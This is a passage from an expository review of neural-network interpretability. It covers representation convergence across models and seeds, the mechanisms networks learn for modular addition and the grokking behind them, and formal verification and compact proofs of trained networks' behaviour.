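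Wang and colleagues plotted these lists in two dimensions. In all four seeds, the same kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and repeated phrases, occupied similar regions of the plot, and the plots developed in similar ways during training. But different heads did the same job in different seeds. For example, the positions of the few heads that continue repeated phrases, predicting "cat" after "the" if "the cat" appeared earlier, varied from seed to seed.

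The overall comparison was largely visual, and the plotting method can distort large distances. Susceptibilities describe how heads affect predictions and do not compare activations directly. A comparison based on eight broad kinds of token could easily miss a difference like the one Yang and Park found between runs that had all learned the same tasks to nearly the same loss.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

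The networks in these experiments shared an architecture, but Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed a much broader kind of agreement in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They suggest that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learned from images and another from text.

To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give images to one and the matching captions to the other. They can calculate CKA as usual, treating each image and its caption as the same input. They can also find, for each input, the ten other inputs with the closest internal representations in each model, and calculate what fraction the two lists share. Huh and colleagues reported that agreement rose with model capability, and took this as evidence of convergence.

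Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two reasons why larger models could score higher without having more in common. The first is width. The CKA between unrelated representations isn't zero, and it tends to grow with the number of dimensions. If we shuffle the inputs of one model at random, the average CKA over all possible shuffles is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A d_B}}{n-1}, \qquad d = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

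a known formula that Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use to analyse the correction. Here $n$ is the number of inputs, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a model's centred similarity matrix. The number $d$ is the model's effective dimension, which equals 10 if its codes vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any other.

For the XOR networks, $d$ is 1.8 for A and about 1.15 for B, so the chance CKA, averaged over all shuffles of the four inputs, is 0.48. Their actual CKA is far lower, at 0.044. With 1,024 inputs, the chance CKA would be about 0.01 for two models with 10 effective dimensions each and about 0.10 for two models with 100 each. For shared neighbours, the chance level is $10/1023$, or about 1%, regardless of width.

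The second reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which tends to raise the reported score. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. A 24-layer and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above their average.

### How the correction works

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring what the whole procedure would give if the inputs were unrelated.

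1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers, with each image matched to its own caption, and keep the highest score $T$.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model. Recalculate all the scores and again keep the highest. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled ones in order. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the threshold $c$ is the 191st of the 201 scores.
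4. Report the calibrated score $\max\bigl(\frac{T-c}{1-c},\,0\bigr)$.

A perfect score stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. If the images and captions were unrelated, the calibrated score would be above zero at most 5% of the time. The correction can change which pair of models scores higher. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, while a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 becomes 0.077.

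They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. Other global measures also lost their trends. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. With a version of CKA that is sensitive to the distances between close neighbours, no agreement remained after calibration. So larger models seemed to agree more on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are.

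Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They see this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. They caution that their scores can show whether there is evidence for convergence but cannot prove it.

### Two replies

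*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure counts how many links two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the inputs.

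After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and agreement generally rose with model size. You et al. then reduced the weight of each shared link according to how much its relative length differed between the two models. When a 10% mismatch removed about 60% of a link's weight, neighbour agreement fell to 39% of its original level and tree agreement to 35%. Some decrease was inevitable, but agreement also rose less steeply with model size as the length requirement became stricter. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

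Shi and colleagues question how global the tree measure is. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree lacked that link, adding it and removing a longer one would make the tree shorter. In the model pairs they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would explain, but it was unclear whether this increased with model size.

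Shi and colleagues object to the threshold used by Gröger and colleagues. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension, which need not be the layers where the real match is best. One such layer in a large model can raise the threshold for the whole model. Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The trend in the table is the average rank correlation between the highest CKA and language model size, so it would be 1 if the score always rose with size.

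| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers (the middle or the last) and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. But they had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three models fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

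How the activations are prepared may be a more serious problem for both hypotheses. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, CKA and neighbour agreement both rose with model size (trends of 0.70 and 0.84) when Shi and colleagues first clipped extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, both fell with size (−1.00 and −0.92). Gröger's calibration, by contrast, leaves the neighbour trend almost unchanged.

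Agreement also depends on the number of inputs. In vision–language pairs, the median overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 9.1% with 256 images to 0.85% with 16,384. In a larger set, an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the comparison tests finer distinctions. The chance level fell even faster, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so agreement rose from about 2 to about 14 times chance. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap changed little. A statement that two models share neighbours therefore means little unless it gives the number of images and the number of neighbours compared.

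### What repeats from one run to the next

Separately trained copies of one model agree at a much finer scale than different models do. Shi and colleagues measured how quickly models' agreement on nearest neighbours fell as they increased the number of images 64-fold. At the median rates they found, vision–language pairs would keep about 9% of their original overlap, pairs of vision models about 42%, and Pythia models that differ only in their random seed about 96%.

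Agreement between runs also depends on the training procedure. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input through a hidden layer, with different seeds and different samples of the data. Without a weight penalty, none of 48 pairs of runs met their preset standards for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they used. With a weight penalty, agreement on all three became reliable from 4,096 examples, as the linear theory would suggest. The researchers also tested nonlinear image classifiers, comparing a nine-unit linear layer just before the output. All 96 pairs trained with a weight penalty on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours and relative distances. All 96 pairs without the penalty also agreed on neighbours, although the researchers had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable.

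Overall accuracy, the broad grouping of inputs and the information a well-trained probe can extract seem to repeat across training runs of the same model. Exact distances repeat only under some training procedures. The random seed or the order of training can change which units or heads perform a function, which individual inputs the model gets wrong and how well it can learn a new task. Findings about how a model groups its inputs may well hold for a retrained copy, but the function of a particular head would need to be checked again.

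## Modular addition, a small case explained in full

In modular addition, the count goes back to zero when it reaches a fixed number $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. The task is to compute $(a+b) \bmod p$ for any $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$. Small networks can learn it perfectly, and there are few enough inputs to test every one. Researchers have examined the internals of the trained networks, retrained them with new random seeds and proved theorems about what they should contain, so we can check the results of each method against the others.

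### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 113. Each number had its own separate input, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6. From the trained weights they worked out this procedure, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for a whole number $k$, the frequency:

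1. The embedding turns $a$ into $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, a point on a circle, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the hidden layer multiply these values to get the angle of the sum: $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$, and similarly for the sine.
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
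4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies.

For example, if $p=5$, $a=3$, $b=4$ and $k=1$, the two numbers sit at 216° and 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of 2.

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for $k=1$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score for $k=2$ | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
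| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick out 2, but it leads the next candidates by only 0.69. With both frequencies the lead is 2.5.

This matters much more when $p$ is large. With $p=113$, any single frequency $k$ gives two wrong answers a score of $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.998. For $k=14$, these are the answers off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn of 113. For $k=35$, the same two answers score −0.99. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we add their scores with equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

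### Removing parts of the network

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $7.2\times10^{-8}$, so the rest was apparently noise.

They also found that the output weights mainly use ten directions in the hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing (about 4.73).

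Some of the network remains unexplained. A formula with a single frequency captured at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 hidden units, but not in the other 79. Deleting frequencies also gives better evidence of which ones the network relies on than of how it combines them.

### Changes before the test accuracy rose

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

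Nanda and colleagues calculated two further losses to see what happened in between. The restricted loss is the loss when the outputs keep only the five frequencies. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those five are removed from the outputs.

| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | still high | begins to fall | rises |
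| 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle period, the network came to rely on the waves even for examples it had already memorized. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, then removed what was left of the memorized solution. Without weight decay or some other regularization, the networks did not grok.

These measures use the frequencies of the finished network, so they are not quite advance warnings. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest excluded loss, but someone would still have to know that the network uses waves. They also say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

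A network's hidden layer can contain much of the right structure even when its outputs are almost always wrong. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied ReLU networks trained with so many wrong labels that they never generalized. The networks' input weights still formed nearly square waves, and the positions of these waves mostly had the relationship needed for addition. Idealized networks built with the same wave positions reached 95.8% accuracy, while the originals scored 0.40%. The researchers supplied the clean wave shapes themselves, so the originals did not contain a working solution.

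### A second algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with $p=59$ and concluded that some of them added in a different way. They called the procedure above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both put the numbers on circles, but the Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles:

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}2\,\bigl(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}2,\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}2\bigr).$$

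All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network then has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do both with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units are enough for an absolute value: $|z| = \mathrm{relu}(z) + \mathrm{relu}(-z)$. The score for candidate $c$ is approximately

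$$\bigl|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}2\bigr|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the extra factor is 0.81, so 2 still scores highest, but its lead shrinks from 0.69 to 0.56. The method fails when two numbers are exactly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network needs several circles to compensate for these failures. One of Zhong's networks got 33% of answers right with a single circle and 91% with three.

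In that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs from each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network's attention was constant, so it could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. A comparison network with ordinary attention behaved more like a Clock.

Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention usually learned the Pizza and those with more learned the Clock, with a sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they learned the Clock. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks near the transition may combine the two algorithms.

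Most runs did not clearly fit either description. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

### Whether the two algorithms are really different

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that any whole number below 15 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 5. Each group of hidden units with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups leave only one. In one of Zhong's Pizza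 networks, units with frequency 15 that responded strongly to a number also responded to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because their response repeats about every 3.9 numbers (59/15). The Clock network that McCracken and colleagues examined showed the same kind of pattern.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They start from the finding that a first-layer hidden unit's weighted input is close to $\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi')$. If $\phi = \phi'$, this equals

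$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi.$$

However many units there are, their weighted inputs then depend on only two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the representation is a disc. If $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are independent, the representation is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The circle of summed angles that the Clock requires can't occur in either case.

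The researchers checked the phases in hundreds of trained networks and found them nearly equal with both kinds of attention. In a Clock network they downloaded from Zhong's project, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in one frequency group, and the points formed a disc. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, learned the torus.

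This is good evidence that the first hidden layers are alike, but the theorem assumes the form of the units and so excludes the products that a Clock would need. The differences Zhong and colleagues measured also remain. For example, the two inputs had almost the same effect on the outputs in the Pizza network (an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between their gradients), but not in the Clock network (0.33). Nanda's deletions can't distinguish the two algorithms, because both depend on the same frequencies. The sines and cosines are well established, but how the network combines them is still in dispute, even though researchers have all the weights and can run every input.

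### Why the best network uses waves

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the waves found in trained networks from a general preference for large margins, which would explain why training produces them. A network's margin on an example is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong score, and its margin on a dataset is the smallest of these. Larger weights would inflate the margin, so they compared networks whose weights have the same overall size. An earlier theorem shows that as a penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalized loss approach the largest possible margin.

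Morwani and colleagues apply this to networks with one hidden layer in which each unit contributes $(u_a + v_b)^2 w_c$ to the score of candidate $c$. They prove that in every network with the largest margin, each unit's $u$, $v$ and $w$ are cosine waves of the same frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one unit.

When we expand the square, $u_a^2$ and $v_b^2$ each depend on only one input, so on average they don't help to separate right from wrong answers. That leaves the product $2u_av_b$. Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, a unit's contribution to the margin is proportional to

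$$\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j),$$

where $\hat u(j)$ is the strength and phase of the wave of frequency $j$ in $u$. Each term multiplies three strengths, while the limit on the weights applies to the sum of their squares. If a unit divides its weights equally between two frequencies, every strength falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and every product by a factor of about 2.8. Two such products add up to only 71% of the original, so it is better for each unit to specialize.

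Across units, however, the total contribution can be shared without increasing the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues measure that size by cubing the length of each unit's list of weights and adding up the cubes, and a unit's contribution also grows with the cube of its length. In the example with $p=5$, a network that puts its total into $k=1$ has a lead of 0.69, and one that shares it equally between both frequencies has a lead of 1.25.

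The theorem requires squared units, all $p^2$ pairs in the training data, at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units and this unusual measure of size. It describes the best network but does not prove that training will reach it. In experiments that met these conditions, training approached the predicted margin and almost every unit had a single frequency. In ReLU networks with an ordinary weight penalty, a typical unit had about 90% of the strength of its input weights in one frequency. Morwani and colleagues also construct a network that fits every example without this pattern, so low loss alone does not guarantee it.

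### The order of learning

Kunin and colleagues use their method of alternating gradient flows to predict the order in which the waves appear. The method starts with tiny weights, so every hidden unit is dormant and has almost no effect on the output. Training then alternates between two phases:

1. Each dormant unit turns towards the direction that best matches the remaining error. The authors call the quality of this match its utility, the average product of the unit's output and the error. Units with higher utility tend to grow faster, and the first to reach a set size becomes active.
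2. The active units adjust together until they can't lower the loss any further. This leaves a new error for the dormant units to match.

This version of modular addition represents each number $a$ by the same list of $p$ values, shifted by $a$ places. The utility is highest for a unit with only the strongest frequency in this list. Once the network has learned that frequency, the error no longer contains it, and the next strongest frequency gives the highest utility.

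In one experiment with $p=20$, the list combined three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. From the data alone, the formula predicts that the loss will plateau at about 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before reaching zero, and the network did learn the waves from strongest to weakest. The proofs assume squared units, training on all pairs and several units becoming active together.

Nanda's networks instead received each number as a list with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. Such a list contains all frequencies at equal strength, so the theory gives no order for them.

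### What the seed decides

Nanda and colleagues trained the same transformer with five seeds. Every run used waves, but the frequencies varied.

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency appears in more than two runs. The task's symmetry explains why. If we multiply every number by 3 modulo 113, the addition table stays correct, since $3a + 3b = 3(a+b)$, but each wave changes to another frequency. Because 113 is prime, we can change any frequency into any other by choosing the right multiplier. The complete table therefore gives no frequency an advantage, though a random 30% of it might give some a slight one.

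This also shows how a similarity score can miss a shared algorithm. If the embeddings consisted only of perfect circles, the CKA between two runs with no frequency in common, such as seeds 1 and 2, would be exactly zero. Yet inspection showed that both runs use waves in the same way.

The starting weights may determine the frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that frequencies compete within each hidden unit. The frequency that comes to dominate has a large starting strength and input and output waves that are already well aligned. So someone who knows the random seed, and therefore the starting weights, could in principle predict the frequencies, even though the data alone doesn't determine them.

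Even the number of frequencies depends on the set-up. He et al. trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden units on every pair for $p=23$, and it used all 11 possible frequencies, as Morwani's theorem would suggest. Nanda's transformers used three to five of 56 possible frequencies, but the theorem doesn't cover transformers or training on only some of the pairs.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that an earlier theory of training describes the weights as waves from the start and so assumes that waves are relevant to the task. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

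### Why other tasks may be harder

The predictions rely on an exact symmetry. Morwani and colleagues extended their method to other problems, including combining permutations, but their main theorem for groups needs an extra condition that holds only for permutations of up to five objects. Language has only approximate symmetries, such as the one Karkada and colleagues used to predict the circle of months.

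The researchers also knew the right answer to every input and already understood the mathematics of rotation, so they could recognize the waves. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis still took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task. Others have since built mathematical proofs on such interpretations. Researchers still disagree about which algorithm networks learn for multiplication in other groups.

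Some of the findings may carry over to large language models, as Kunin and colleagues cite reports of similar waves in those models when they do arithmetic. But those models also do many other things, and finding the waves doesn't show how much of a model's arithmetic depends on them.

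## Mathematical proofs about a trained network

Nanda and colleagues could establish the exact accuracy of their modular addition network by running it on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. An image classifier has far too many possible inputs for that. Formal verification is a way to prove that a property holds for every input in a set without running the network on each one. Given a network with fixed weights, a set of inputs, and a property the outputs should have, a program called a verifier searches for a proof or for a counterexample, which is an input in the set for which the property fails.

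### Bounding the outputs

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.6 when $x$ is between 0 and 1. The simplest method passes intervals instead of single numbers through the network. If $x$ is in $[0,1]$, then $h_1$ is in $[0,1]$ and $h_2$ is in $[0, 0.5]$. The smallest possible value of $h_1 - h_2$ is $0 - 0.5$ and the largest is $1 - 0$, so $y$ is in $[-0.5, 1]$.

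This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The output $y$ equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that, so its true range is $[0, 0.5]$. The bound is loose because the intervals for $h_1$ and $h_2$ are combined as if the two values were independent, when both depend on $x$. An output of −0.5 would require $x = 0$ in the first unit and $x = 1$ in the second.

Better methods keep track of what quantities have in common. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives an example with two inputs that both lie in $[0,2]$. A zonotope describes them with shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1:

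$$x_1 = 1 - \tfrac12\epsilon_1 - \tfrac12\epsilon_3, \qquad x_2 = 1 + \tfrac12\epsilon_1 + \tfrac12\epsilon_2.$$

With intervals, we know only that $x_1 + x_2$ is in $[0,4]$. With the zonotope, $\epsilon_1$ cancels and the sum must be in $[1,3]$.

Another method bounds each ReLU's output between two straight lines. In our network, $h_2$ is never above $0.5x$ and never below $x - 0.5$. Since $h_1 = x$, the output $y$ is at least $x - 0.5x$, which is never negative, and at most $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. This happens to give the exact range. In a larger network, the lines usually leave some slack at each unit, which can grow from layer to layer.

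### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases, for example by splitting the input set. Plain intervals are enough to prove $y \le 0.6$ if we split $[0,1]$ into ten equal pieces. But ten pieces per input means 100,000 boxes for a network with five inputs, and $10^{784}$ for a small 784-pixel image.

The other option is to consider each ReLU's two states separately. If $h_2$ is off, then $y = x$ with $x \le 0.5$. If it is on, then $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network is linear, and standard methods find its exact range quickly. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs.

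Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reduced this work in *Reluplex* by splitting a ReLU into cases only when necessary. While searching for a counterexample, their algorithm lets the values of some units temporarily violate the ReLU function, then corrects them one at a time. They tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden units. They proved, among other properties, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

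Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Network C from the XOR example helps show why. Its output, $1 - \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1) - \mathrm{relu}(1-x_1-x_2)$, checks the logical formula "at least one input is on, and at least one is off". When the inputs are 0 or 1, each ReLU outputs 1 if its condition fails and 0 otherwise, so the network outputs 1 only if the whole formula is true. A longer formula needs one ReLU for each condition.

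Inputs between 0 and 1 don't stand for true or false, but they could still make the first output 1, as (0.5, 0.5) does. We can exclude them with a second output that adds up $x_i - \mathrm{relu}(2x_i - 1)$ over all inputs, because this sum is zero only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. The property "whenever the second output is zero, the first is below 1" then holds exactly when no combination of 0s and 1s makes the formula true. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem.

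### What verifiers can now prove

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the straight-line bounds described above with splitting. It solved 3,164 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers had built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

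| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | correct advice in stated situations | 186 of 186 |
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | stability | 80 of 80 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | electrical limits broken by no more than a set tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | same label after small changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
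| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same label if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every problem for VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 77 unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had already simplified them to make verification easier. But some of the VGGNet16 problems allowed only one pixel to change.

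Verifiers now check more varied properties than they used to. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that most work up to then was on the robustness of image classifiers. In 2026, the benchmark closest to language was a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checked only how the classifier handled those numbers, which is very far from a proof about the language model itself.

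Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier of small colour images that gets 83.5% of test images right. For 66.0% of the test images, a verifier could prove that the classifier's answer was both right and robust to changes of 2/255. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3% of the images, and it ran out of time on 14% instead of 7%.

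These guarantees also depend on the verifier being correct. The tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the overall winner reported only 123. ACT received full marks because no tool found a counterexample, which left the organizers no grounds for rejecting its answers. But the benchmark's designers had filtered out images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose faulty verifiers. On other problems, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organizers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

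Verification can also go wrong because many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, while computers round numbers. Lechner (2022) showed in *Learning verifiable representations* that ignoring the reduced precision of compressed networks can lead to wrong conclusions about their safety. A proof about the original weights may not hold for the compressed version in use.

### Proofs about outputs and hidden layers

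Even a correct proof about a network's outputs doesn't show what its hidden layers represent. Solutions 1 and 2, the two linear networks that compute $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, have different hidden codes, yet any property of the outputs that we prove for one also holds for the other. A verifier also calculates bounds on hidden activations while checking the outputs, but those bounds don't show what the activations encode.

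The hidden layers affect how hard the proof is. One benchmark in the competition uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but its ReLUs are harder to classify as always on or always off. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner still solved all 120 of these problems, but the third-placed tool solved only 94. A proof that uses a network's internal structure may therefore be much shorter than one that ignores it.

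### Turning an interpretation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, using different seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention head and no ReLU layer, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

They first examined one network with the usual interpretability methods. Its attention head weights each number about 3.4 times as heavily as the number one step smaller, so the largest number normally gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the head have little effect on the output.

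To turn this explanation into a proof, they wrote a program that calculates a number from a network's weights, and proved that for any network with this architecture, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The explanation helped them choose which calculations the program could skip. If the explanation is wrong about a network, the guaranteed minimum will be low but still true. They could also use the program to check all 151 networks without interpreting each one from scratch.

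A brute-force proof runs the network on all $64^4$ sequences, or about 16.8 million. The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must get a sequence such as 50, 12, 31, 7 right if it gets a set of simpler sequences right. The simpler sequences have the same largest number (50) and last number (7), and fill the remaining places with copies of 50, 7 and at most one other number from the original. There are only on the order of $64^3$ such cases, however long the sequences are. With ten numbers instead of four, brute force would need more than $10^{18}$ sequences.

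Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, because the head barely attends to numbers well below the maximum, a proof can treat all of them as if they were the most harmful one.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Simpler sequences only | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also groups the small numbers | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |
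| The same without a correction for shared inputs | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third cuts the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 more points. The networks themselves are still 99.9% accurate, and the guarantees are lower only because the shorter proofs skip details that brute force checks.

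The last row shows the same problem as the interval example. When two parts of a network depend on the same number in the sequence, a proof that finds the worst case for each part separately may use 3 for that number in one part and 60 in the other. The correction moves the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other, so that a single calculation covers most of that effect. This doubles the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

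### Why small errors accumulate

A proof must hold in the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Researchers ordinarily test an interpretation by deleting the unexplained parts of the network, or replacing them with average values, and checking whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues instead had to assume that those parts took the most harmful values possible.

Worst-case bounds soon become very pessimistic when parts of a network are unexplained. Suppose a hundred such parts each raise or lower an output by 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the total change is typically about 0.1. But a proof must allow for a change of 1, which occurs when all the signs agree, unless it can rule that case out.

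The attention head is a real example. Its preference for large numbers comes from a product of several matrices, and one direction in this product is about 620 times stronger than the next, so keeping only that direction changes very little. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix before multiplying, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation, or at least none that people could read, for why such errors don't build up. If so, even a good interpretation of a large network might not give a useful proof.

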